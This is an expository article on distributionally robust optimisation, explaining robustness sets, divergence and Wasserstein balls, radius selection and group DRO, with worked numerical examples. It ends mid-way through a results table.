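# Neighbourhood and structure-based robustness sets: when worst-case guarantees cost test accuracy

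## Worst-case risk and the choice of a robustness set

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method of training prediction models for use on data that may differ from the training data. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on the training examples. DRO instead minimises the model's highest error over a robustness set, which is a set of distributions that future data might follow. The modeller has to choose this set. If it leaves out the distribution that the future data follow, the worst-case guarantee does not apply. If it is very wide, training protects against distributions that never occur, which may make the model less accurate on the data it is used on.

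Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Robust optimisation, a related method from the 1970s, ignores probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome. This can make it too conservative to use, which led researchers to consider worst cases over distributions instead. The early sets held every distribution with given moments, such as a mean and a variance, including implausible ones that ample data would rule out. Partly to avoid excess caution, researchers in the 2010s turned to neighbourhoods of the observed data, which a modeller can shrink as data accumulate, though these are now often criticised as too cautious as well.

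### Risk, environments and shifts

A hospital uses a model to predict how many days each new patient will stay. The inputs, or covariates, $X$ are what staff record at admission, and the outcome $Y$ is the length of stay. A loss function scores each prediction, for instance by the squared difference between predicted and actual days. The model's *risk* is its expected loss, which is the average loss over the distribution of patients, including those who have not arrived yet.

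Nobody can compute that average, because nobody has the whole distribution. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) uses the average over the training examples instead and picks the model with the lowest value, so the hospital fits its model to last year's patients as well as it can. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this assumes test data and training data share a distribution. Often they don't. An *environment* is one source of data with its own distribution. A second hospital with older patients and different scanners is a second environment, and so is the first hospital ten years later.

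A joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors, $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$, and either can change between environments. In a *covariate shift*, only $P(X)$ changes. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons. The pictures look different, but the rule linking a picture to its label stays the same.

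In a *Y|X shift*, or concept shift, the same inputs go with different outcomes. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model on Californian census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it in Puerto Rico. A person with the same recorded education and job has different odds of earning that much there. They suspect that missing variables explain the difference. Census records leave out much of the local economy, just as medical records leave out habits that affect disease rates.

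The two kinds of shift can't always be separated cleanly. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of a Y|X shift is arbitrary when some test inputs lie where the training distribution puts no mass, because $P(Y\mid X)$ has no determinate value there. The cartoons are test inputs of this kind. A set of photographs contains no evidence about how to label a cartoon, so the belief that the labelling rule has stayed fixed comes from prior knowledge of cats.

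The distinction still matters for robustness. When only the inputs shift, one good model may work everywhere, but Liu and colleagues argue that under a Y|X shift a model may have to do worse in one place to do well in another. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a later and larger version of the same study, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that Y|X shifts were the most prevalent kind across eight tabular datasets.

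### The minimax objective and its certificate

DRO replaces the single risk that ERM minimises with a worst case:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell(\theta;X,Y)$ for its loss on one example, and $Q$ for a candidate test distribution. $\mathbb{E}_Q$ is the average over examples drawn from $Q$, and $\mathcal{Q}$ is the robustness set. The supremum, $\sup$, is the smallest number that no risk in the set exceeds, which is the maximum when a worst distribution exists. For each model, the supremum gives the highest risk anywhere in $\mathcal{Q}$, and the outer minimisation selects the model for which that risk is lowest. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, and a sample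 average replaces the expectation, the objective is ERM.

The set has several names. Kuhn and colleagues call it an "ambiguity set", Hu and colleagues an "uncertainty set", and Yang and colleagues a "perturbation class". Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) call it a "credal set" in *Structured Credal Learning*, using a term from imprecise probability theory for a convex set of plausible distributions. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) call it a "robustness set" in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*.

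The guarantee takes one line. Let $Q^{*}$ be the distribution that the model actually meets. If $Q^{*}\in\mathcal{Q}$, then for every $\theta$

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q^{*}}\big[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\big]\ \le\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\big],$$

because no member of a set can exceed the set's supremum. The right-hand side is the *certificate*, a word that *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) applies to a computable bound of this kind. The inequality holds for any model whatever, the ERM model included. Robust training adds nothing to its validity and only pushes the bound down.

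The bound can fail to help in two ways. The first is that $Q^{*}$ may lie outside $\mathcal{Q}$, in which case the inequality is no longer guaranteed and the test loss can exceed the certificate by any amount. Kuhn and colleagues state a theorem in which the modeller builds the set from a sample so that it contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability, and the bound then holds with at least that probability for all models at once. But the theorem assumes that the sample and the test data come from the same distribution, so it accounts only for chance variation in which patients were sampled. Records from one hospital, however many, can't give a probability that another hospital's distribution lies in the set, so under a real change in distribution $Q^{*}\in\mathcal{Q}$ has to be assumed. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction between earlier work, which shrinks the radius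 as the sample grows, and their own, which keeps it fixed to allow for real change.

The other failure comes from a set that is too large. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every possible distribution of inputs and labels, every classifier has a certificate of 100% error, because the set includes a distribution under which all its answers are wrong. This bound is correct but uninformative, and the objective cannot rank a good classifier above a bad one. Less extreme sets can rank models, but they do so using cases that may never arise, and the top-ranked model can perform poorly on the cases that do arise.

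### Neighbourhoods, mixtures and causal shifts

A *neighbourhood set* contains every distribution within a fixed distance, the radius, of the training distribution. The distance can be a divergence, which measures how much one must reweight the training examples, or a transport distance, which measures how far one must move them. The modeller needs only one dataset but must specify how large the shift may be. The definition doesn't restrict how a shift comes about, so a neighbourhood usually contains covariate shifts, Y|X shifts and combinations of the two. Venkatesh and colleagues object that the radius comes from outside the data and that the worst distribution in the neighbourhood is often hard to interpret as anything real.

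A modeller with data from several environments can use them to define the robustness set. The *mixture hull* is the set of all weighted averages of the environments' distributions. With three hospitals, it contains every patient population that could be formed by mixing the three. A weighted average of risks never exceeds the largest of them, so the worst mixture is always a single environment, and training reduces to minimising the highest risk among the environments (group DRO). The modeller does not need to choose a radius but must assume that the listed environments cover the relevant shifts. A fourth hospital with a different treatment policy may lie outside the hull, however much data the first three supply.

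The remaining family needs some causal vocabulary. A *structural causal model* gives, for each variable, a rule that produces its value from its direct causes and a random disturbance. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (2021) has an example with three variables: a driver's risk aversion $R$, whether the driver takes a driving class, $C$, and whether the driver has an accident, $A$. One way to write the rules is

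$$R := N_R,\qquad C := f(R,N_C),\qquad A := g(R,C,N_A),$$

where the $N$ terms are independent disturbances and $:=$ means that the right side produces the left. An *intervention* replaces one or more rules and leaves the rest alone. If an insurer offers lower premiums to drivers who have taken the class, more risk-seeking drivers enrol. The rule $f$ changes, while the rules for risk aversion and accidents stay as they were.

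As an invented example, suppose half of all drivers are cautious, with a 2% yearly chance of an accident, half are risk-seeking, with a 10% chance, and the class has no effect on accident risk. Before the discount, 80% of the cautious and 20% of the risk-seeking take the class, so the accident rate is 3.6% among those who took it and 8.4% among those who didn't. After the discount, 80% of both groups take it, and the rate is 6% either way. An insurer that records only the class faces a costly Y|X shift. If the insurer also records risk aversion, the shift is a covariate shift, because the chance of an accident given both variables has not changed. Kostin and colleagues describe the same effect in a linear model, where a shift that acts directly on the inputs alone can change both $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ when a hidden common cause links inputs and outcome.

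A *causal shift set* holds every distribution that the model yields under a stated class of interventions. For the insurer, it might include every possible pattern of enrolment, with accident rates among class-takers ranging from 2% to 10%. A neighbourhood wide enough to include the shift caused by the discount might also include distributions in which cautious drivers crash more than reckless ones. Yang and colleagues point out that a ball may contain shifts the mechanism cannot produce if it is large, and miss some that it can produce if it is small. Causal approaches can still involve a choice of size. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) explains that in anchor regression, a method that learns directions of shift from an observed source of variation, a strength parameter acts like a radius. The value of a causal set also depends on whether its fixed rules hold. A harsh winter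 that raises everyone's accident rate lies outside the insurer's set. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) shows that a model trained against the wrong interventions may do worse on the test distributions than the plain causal function, which predicts the outcome from its causes.

### What "over-conservative" can mean

Critics apply this word to at least three different defects, and evidence of one is not evidence of another. In the hospital example, ERM might have an average squared error of 12 on next year's patients, and a robust model 16. The highest errors anywhere in the robustness set might be 40 for ERM and 25 for the robust model.

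The robust model's certificate is 25 and its error is 16, so the certificate is *loose* by 9. This slack matters to anyone who uses the bound to plan beds, but it does not make any prediction worse. Some slack comes from how modellers build sets. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) observes that a set which contains the true distribution with a given probability provides a stronger guarantee than a valid bound requires. The set's shape also contributes. According to *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a set whose geometry fits the real uncertainty badly may need a larger radius to include the true distribution, and it then includes many other distributions as well.

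Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, attribute the familiar conservatism of DRO to the non-parametric setting, in which the modeller assumes almost nothing about the distribution's form, rather than to DRO itself. For estimation from corrupted data, they prove that one neighbourhood-type set is the smallest confidence set for the unknown distribution at a given confidence level. Their result concerns corrupted samples, so it does not settle what happens when a hospital's patients change. It does suggest that a tighter bound requires further assumptions, and mixture hulls and causal shift sets are two ways of making them.

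An *accuracy cost* is an increase in prediction error, and its size depends on the baseline and the test distribution. On next year's patients, the robust model's error exceeds ERM's by 4. If the hospital instead meets the distribution that is worst for ERM, the robust model's error is at least 15 lower than ERM's. Liu and colleagues use a different baseline. They report *relative regret*, which is a model's loss on the target distribution divided by the lowest loss that any model in the class attains there, minus one. If the best model for next year's patients would have an error of 11, relative regret is about 45% for the robust model and 9% for ERM, so ERM also has an accuracy cost relative to the best model.

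Operations researchers have several more such measures. An earlier review, also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), distinguishes nominal regret, the loss from allowing for more ambiguity than there is, from worst-case regret, the loss from allowing for too little. Its "price of pessimism" is the loss from using no distributional information beyond the range of possible outcomes. Robustness sets based on causal structure can also reduce accuracy. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, point out that a model built only on the direct causes of the outcome predicts suboptimally on moderately shifted data because it is made to withstand arbitrarily strong interventions on the covariates.

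Hu and colleagues call DRO "too pessimistic" for a different reason. They prove that in classification, the robust objective can return the same model as ERM. Suppose the robustness set contains every reweighting that at most doubles the weight of any example. A classifier with 10% error then has a worst-case error of 20%, and one with 15% error has 30%. All mistakes count the same, so the worst case depends only on how many there are, and the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. Their proof covers neighbourhoods based on any f-divergence, a broad family of reweighting distances, as long as the worst-case error stays below 100%. "Pessimistic" is an odd word for this result, since the model loses no accuracy relative to ERM and gains no robustness.

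The equivalence is exact for error counts, but in practice people train classifiers on smooth substitutes such as the logistic loss, for which Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result. With an unrestricted class of models and full knowledge of the training distribution, the robust objective still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for that distribution. With limited data and a limited class of models, it has the same solutions as ERM under a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. In regression, training and testing can use the same squared loss, so the steeper loss can provide real robustness, though it remains sensitive to outliers.

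## Neighbourhoods of the training distribution

Neighbourhood sets are defined by either a divergence or a transport distance, and the choice determines which test distributions they include. A divergence allows a test hospital to have the same kinds of patient as the training data in different proportions. A transport distance also allows patients who differ slightly from anyone in the training data.

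### Balls that reweight the data

Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ a candidate test distribution. The likelihood ratio $dQ/dP$ gives, for each case, how many times more probable the case is under $Q$ than under $P$. An *f-divergence* averages a penalty on that ratio, and the ball of radius $\rho$ contains every $Q$ whose average penalty is at most $\rho$:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],\qquad \mathcal{Q}_\rho=\{Q:\ D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho\}.$$

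The function $f$ is convex with $f(1)=0$, so the divergence is zero when every probability is unchanged. With $n$ training examples, the centre is the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/n on each example. A candidate $Q$ is a list of weights $q_1,\dots,q_n$ that sum to one, and its divergence from the centre is $\frac1n\sum_i f(nq_i)$.

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, describe the search for the worst $Q$ as a game against an adversary who reweights the examples within a budget. Suppose a model has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four patients, for an average of 2.5. Here is what the adversary does under three common choices of $f$:

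| Ball | Penalty $f(t)$ | Radius | Weights on the four patients | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | $t\log t-t+1$ | 0.25 | 0.07, 0.13, 0.27, 0.53 | 3.27 |
| Chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Conditional value at risk, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ | 0 up to $t=1/\alpha$, infinite beyond | any | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.5 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps each weight at $1/\alpha$ times its original size and imposes no other penalty. At $\alpha=\tfrac12$ no weight can more than double, so the adversary puts all the weight on the half of the patients with the higher losses. The radii are on different scales, so the last column can't be used to rank the three balls by caution.

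All three adversaries can only reweight the same four patients. If $Q$ gave any probability to a fifth kind of patient, absent from the data, the likelihood ratio would be infinite and so would the divergence. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the divergence is infinite in this case only if $f$ grows faster than the ratio. For the total variation distance, $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ grows only in proportion to the ratio, so a distribution in a ball of radius 0.1 can place a tenth of its probability on patients unlike any in the sample. Most papers that use this ball add a condition to exclude such distributions.

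The KL weights follow from a short calculation. The adversary maximises $\sum_i q_i\ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, subject to $\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)\le\rho$ and $\sum_i q_i=1$. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the first constraint and $\mu$ on the second, setting the derivative for each $q_i$ to zero gives

$$\ell_i-\lambda\big(\log(nq_i)+1\big)-\mu=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}.$$

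A patient's weight grows exponentially with their loss. In the table $\lambda$ is about 1.44, so each extra unit of loss doubles the weight. A larger radius $\rho$ lowers $\lambda$, which makes weight grow faster with loss. Once $\rho$ reaches $\log n$, about 1.39 for four patients, the adversary can put all the weight on one patient, and robust training minimises the largest training loss. A patient whose loss is huge because of a clerical error gets as much weight as a real hard case with the same loss.

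Putting these weights back into the objective gives its *dual* form, an equivalent problem in which a search over one number replaces the search over distributions:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}_\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

The upper bound also follows from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves. The formula gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ for every $Q$ and every positive $\lambda$, and the divergence is at most $\rho$ inside the ball.

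### Tail losses and the statistical cost of large balls

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work with a family of penalties that behave like $t^k$ for large ratios:

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)},\qquad k>1.$$

At $k=2$ this is half the chi-squared penalty in the table, and as $k$ falls to 1 it becomes KL. They prove that the worst-case loss over the ball equals

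$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^{\,k_*}\big]\Big)^{1/k_*}+\eta\Big\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. Losses below the threshold $\eta$ drop out, and the power $k_*$ magnifies those above it. So protection against reweighting is the same thing as attention to the upper tail of the loss distribution under the training data.

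In the four-patient example, a chi-squared radius of 0.2 corresponds to $\rho=0.1$, and the best threshold is $\eta=0$. All four patients therefore affect the objective, and the formula gives $\sqrt{1.2\times7.5}=3$, as in the table. At a chi-squared radius of about 1.22, the best threshold rises to 2. The two patients with the lowest losses then have no influence, so the model's fit to them can get somewhat worse without raising the objective.

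CVaR has the simplest form, $\inf_\eta\{\alpha^{-1}\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+]+\eta\}$, which is the average loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the whole. It doesn't require specifying that subpopulation in advance. Duchi and Namkoong study two stylised problems, estimating a mean and fitting a linear regression, in which the data mix several groups without recording who belongs to which. In both, as $\alpha$ falls to zero, the CVaR estimate approaches the one that minimises the highest loss across the hidden groups. A drawback of leaving the subpopulation unspecified is that the worst tenth of patients, for example, may have nothing in common except the model's high loss on them.

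Their simulations show a trade-off between average and tail performance. In one, they trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with five inputs and then rotated the true decision boundary in the test data. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the most robust model, with $k=1.5$, had the lowest under large rotations. I would not read much into the result for large rotations.

Under the hinge loss used there, a model that outputs zero for everyone has a loss of 1 on any test set, so once the rotation has reversed most labels, outputs near zero give a lower loss than confident predictions.

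Large balls also need more data. Duchi and Namkoong measure how far the trained model's worst-case risk lies above the lowest achievable one. For $k\ge2$ this excess falls as $n^{-1/2}$, the usual rate in statistics, up to a logarithmic factor. For smaller $k$ the ball is larger and the rate slows to $n^{-1/k_*}$. Halving the excess takes 4 times as many examples at $k=2$, 8 times at $k=1.5$ and 32 times at $k=1.25$. They prove that no other method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, because the objective depends on high moments of the loss, which rare large losses dominate. Typical problems can need less data, since under smoothness conditions the estimates converge at the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for any $k$.

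### Balls that move the data

The Wasserstein distance is the best-known transport distance. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain it with two piles of earth. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much earth goes from each place in one pile to each place in the other, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. In its order-two form,

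$$W_2(Q,P)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\|Z-Z'\|^2\big]\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $Z$ follows $Q$, $Z'$ follows $P$ and $\pi$ is their joint distribution. The order-one form leaves out the square and the root. The ball of radius $r$ contains every distribution that the adversary can build by moving training examples at a total cost within the budget, and the destinations need not appear in the data.

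Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, use a general cost $c(z,z')$ for moving an example from $z'$ to $z$. With a total budget $\delta$, the dual is

$$\sup_{Q}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\delta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{z}\big[\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the penalty per unit of transport cost. For a fixed $\gamma$, the problem splits into $n$ separate searches, each for the destination with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty. Giving a move infinite cost forbids it. Later work uses this to build causal knowledge into the distance, and Blanchet and colleagues use it to keep outcomes fixed so that only the inputs move.

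For a linear model with squared loss, the whole worst case collapses into one line. Let $\beta$ be the coefficients, let $e_i=Y_i-\beta^\top X_i$ be the error on example $i$, and let $\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)$ be the average squared error on the training data. If the adversary moves $X_i$ by $\Delta_i$, the error becomes $e_i-\beta^\top\Delta_i$. The triangle inequality for root mean squares gives

$$\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_i(e_i-\beta^\top\Delta_i)^2}\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)}+\sqrt{\tfrac1n\sum_i(\beta^\top\Delta_i)^2}.$$

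Hölder's inequality bounds each $|\beta^\top\Delta_i|$ by $\|\beta\|_p\|\Delta_i\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$ and the $q$-norm measures the moves. The budget limits the root mean square of $\|\Delta_i\|_q$ to $r$, so the last term is at most $r\|\beta\|_p$. The adversary can reach this bound by pushing each example in the most damaging direction, by a distance proportional to its existing error. The same argument covers plans that split an example among several destinations. Hence

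$$\sqrt{\sup_{Q}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2\big]}=\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)}+r\,\|\beta\|_p.$$

Blanchet and colleagues state the result with $\delta$, a squared distance, so their $\sqrt\delta$ is the radius $r$ here.

The right-hand side is a familiar objective. Statisticians have long penalised large coefficients to keep a model from fitting noise, a practice called *shrinkage* or regularisation. If the cost of a move depends on the largest change in any single input ($q=\infty$), the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the method is the square-root lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the penalty is the Euclidean length of $\beta$, as in a version of ridge regression. Large coefficients are penalised because they amplify input errors. A coefficient of 10, for example, makes the error in the prediction ten times as large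 as the error in the input. For logistic regression and support vector machines, with an order-one cost, the worst case is the average training loss plus the radius times the same kind of norm of the coefficients.

Here is an invented case with one input. Suppose $X$ has mean 0 and variance 1, $Y=2X$ plus independent normal noise of variance 1, and data are plentiful. ERM finds the slope 2. With $r=0.6$, robust training minimises $\sqrt{1+(2-b)^2}+0.6\,b$ over slopes $b$ and picks 1.25:

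| Model | Squared error without shift | Worst-case squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, slope 2 | 1.00 | 4.84 |
| Wasserstein, slope 1.25 | 1.56 | 4.00 |

If no shift happens, the robust model's loss in accuracy is 0.56. At radii above about 0.89, the best slope is zero, so the model's predictions don't depend on its only input.

The worst distribution in this example is a $Y|X$ shift rather than a covariate shift, even though only the inputs move. The adversary chooses each move according to the error, which depends on the outcome. Against the ERM model, the slope that best predicts $Y$ from the moved inputs falls from 2 to about 1.03.

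A divergence ball gives a quite different result on the same data. Duchi and Namkoong show that when a linear model is correct and its noise is symmetric with a single peak, the true coefficients minimise the worst-case risk for every f-divergence. A chi-squared ball of any radius would therefore leave the slope at 2, because reweighting the examples by the size of their loss never favours another line. With finite data the robust estimate may still be noisier than ordinary least squares.

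### Two uses of the radius

Everything so far holds for any radius. The right radius depends on whether it has to cover sampling error, which shrinks with more data, or a real change in distribution, which does not.

When the neighbourhood is meant to cover sampling error, a modeller can calculate its radius $\rho$ from the sample size $n$. As long as no weight reaches zero, the worst-case loss over a chi-squared ball is exactly the average loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of the loss. With $\rho=3.84/n$, the worst-case loss is the average plus 1.96 standard errors, which is a textbook confidence limit. *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zeng and Lam, 2021) reviews results of this kind for divergences in general.

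Choosing the radius of a Wasserstein ball takes more care. Kuhn and colleagues report that in $m$ dimensions the Wasserstein distance between a sample of size $N$ and the distribution it was drawn from falls only as $N^{-1/m}$. In ten dimensions, halving that distance takes about a thousand times as much data. Blanchet and colleagues avoid most of this problem by requiring only that the ball contain, with a chosen confidence, some distribution for which the true coefficients are optimal, even if it excludes the true distribution. The radius then shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. On simulated and real data, this rule performed about as well as cross-validation, which tries many penalties and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out examples.

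Zeng and Lam prove another useful result, a bound on how far a DRO model's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk. The bound depends on the best model's loss and not on the size of the model class, whereas the usual bounds for ERM get worse as the class grows. But the proof, like those of the other results above, assumes that the training and test data have the same distribution. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, conclude that DRO with a vanishing radius protects against overfitting rather than against substantial distribution shifts.

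In the hospital example, a radius chosen for the first use soon becomes too small for the second as records accumulate. Suppose 10% of the hospital's recorded patients are over 80, and the share doubles to 20% with nothing else changed. The chi-squared divergence of the new population from the old is 0.11. A ball of radius $3.84/n$ contains the new population only if the hospital has 34 records or fewer. With 10,000 records the radius is 0.0004, and the robust model is nearly the same as the ERM model. A lasso's accuracy on held-out patients from the same hospital tests only the first use, and is no evidence of how well the lasso would predict at the second hospital.

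For real shift, Duchi and Namkoong keep $\rho$ fixed as $n$ grows. The difficulty is where to get the number. Li and colleagues point out that training data alone give no principled way to choose it, and they study what happens when the modeller has some outside information. For an order-one Wasserstein ball, with bounded data and a loss that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, they bound the excess loss on the target distribution, compared with the best decision for that target, by the sum of four terms:

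- $L$ times the part of the shift that the ball fails to cover;
- a penalty for robustness, which is the rise in the source-optimal decision's loss under the worst distribution in the ball;
- the difference between the lowest achievable losses in the source and the target;
- a sampling error that falls as $n^{-1/2}$.

As the radius grows, the first term falls and the second rises. If the modeller knows the size of the shift but not its direction, the natural radius is that size, because it brings the first term to zero and a larger radius would only increase the second.

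Under this bound, DRO covers more shift in exchange for a larger penalty, so it may not improve on ERM. In the paper's worked example, DRO with any radius below 1 picks the same decision as ERM, and its bound is never lower than ERM's, because each unit of shift covered adds a unit of penalty. A modeller who knows the direction of a shift but badly underestimates its size may do better with robust satisficing, a related method that fixes an acceptable loss and limits how fast losses can exceed it as the distribution moves away from the training distribution. Li and colleagues derive a smaller bound for it in that case.

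Other ways to set a fixed radius use prior knowledge, or variation within the data, to guess at future shifts. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the modeller's estimates of how likely each input is to shift. The method penalises shifts more heavily in inputs that are expected to stay stable, and it performed well in the experiments even when the estimates were imprecise. Duchi and Namkoong suggest sorting the training data by outcome into five groups, holding out a fifth of each, and choosing the $\rho$ and $k$ with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. If a small dataset from an unusually difficult subpopulation is available, they tune on that instead. They call both rules heuristics, since the formal guarantee covers only the shifts inside the chosen ball.

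Ordinary cross-validation is a poor guide to choosing the radius, because it scores models on data that have not shifted. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, note that it can select a radius of zero even when the modeller has good reason to doubt the training distribution. They also criticise fixing a 95% confidence level in advance, because this ignores how much robustness worsens performance in the problem at hand. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* chooses the radius by how often the certificate covers the average loss on held-out batches. This tests the certificate directly, but batches from the training source can test it only against sampling error.

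### What the guarantee assumes

The distance has to match the shift. Suppose a new scanner moves every reading by half a unit, from whole numbers to values ending in .5. The transport distance is half a unit, but the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite because no old value recurs. The doubling of the over-80s, by contrast, is a modest reweighting, but if the extra older patients are 30 years older than those they replace, the order-one transport distance is 3 years. A ball wide enough to include that shift also contains a hospital where everybody is 3 years older and, unless the modeller limits ages to possible values, one where 1% of patients are 300 years older. Transport distances also require a common scale for the inputs, so the modeller has to decide how many years of age equal one unit of blood pressure.

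A mismatched distance can reduce robustness as well as accuracy. Gotoh and colleagues work out what each ball penalises when its radius is small. Smooth divergences penalise the standard deviation of the loss, and total variation penalises half the range between the highest and lowest losses. A ball that only caps how much each weight can grow, as CVaR does, penalises the gap between the average loss and the lowest one. Training can then narrow the low-loss side of the distribution while the high-loss side gets longer, and the resulting model can be less robust than ERM when judged with a different ball. In an inventory problem they examine, the Wasserstein penalty is the same for every decision, so a small ball has no effect on the choice.

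A divergence ball contains the test distribution only if its radius is large enough to cover the shift and every case that can occur at test time has positive probability in training. With continuous inputs, a ball around the sample fails the second condition. A new patient's exact combination of measurements almost never appears in the records, so even the distribution that produced the data lies outside the ball. Duchi and Namkoong therefore define their guarantee on a ball around the true training distribution and treat the sample version as an estimate that improves with $n$. Their convergence rates measure the quality of that estimate.

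Neither family needs environment labels or a causal graph. One year's records from one hospital are enough to train the model, even if nobody knows which patients came from which clinic or why the population might change. Duchi and Namkoong observe that one can always describe a divergence ball as a set of interventions on some hidden variable, but they do not specify those interventions.

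## Mixtures of training environments and extrapolation beyond them

A hospital group that knows which site each record came from has evidence about how patient populations differ. A mixture hull relies on this evidence, and extensions of the hull extrapolate the differences between sites beyond the training data.

### The worst mixture is a single environment

Let $P_1,\dots,P_m$ be the distributions of $m$ training environments. Their mixture hull is

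$$\mathcal{Q}_{\text{mix}}=\Big\{\sum_{k=1}^m q_kP_k:\ q_k\ge0,\ \sum_{k=1}^m q_k=1\Big\},$$

where $q_k$ is the share of the test population that comes from environment $k$. Write $R_k(\theta)$ for the model's risk in environment $k$. Group DRO only has to minimise the largest of these $m$ risks because, for every $Q$ in the hull,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;X,Y)]=\sum_{k=1}^m q_kR_k(\theta)\ \le\ \max_kR_k(\theta).$$

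A model's error on a mixture of training environments is highest when all the weight is on the worst environment. If the model's squared errors at three hospitals are 10, 12 and 20, its error is 14 on an equal mix of their patients and at most 20 on any mix.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) describes the hull as wider than the usual divergence ball but with fewer degrees of freedom. Its Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training photographs in four groups, the smallest of which has 56. The hull of the four groups has three dimensions, since three weights determine the fourth, while a divergence ball around the same photographs has 4,794. Yet the hull includes a test population consisting only of the smallest group, at a chi-squared divergence of about 85 from the training data. A ball of that radius would also include the uniform distribution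 on any other 56 photographs, such as the 56 that the model gets most wrong.

### Group DRO on images and text

Sagawa and colleagues chose their groups using prior knowledge of misleading patterns. In Waterbirds, a model distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. The four groups are the combinations of bird and background, and waterbirds on land are the rarest. CelebA contains 162,770 photographs of celebrities labelled as blond or dark-haired, but only 1,387 show blond men. In MultiNLI, a model classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, but in 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs the second sentence contains a negation and still follows from the first.

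The researchers trained ResNet50 on the images and BERT on the text, both standard networks in 2020. They compared ERM with group DRO and with upweighting, which samples every group equally often. Average accuracy is accuracy on test data with the same distribution as the training data. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | ERM: average, worst group | Upweighting: average, worst group | Group DRO: average, worst group |
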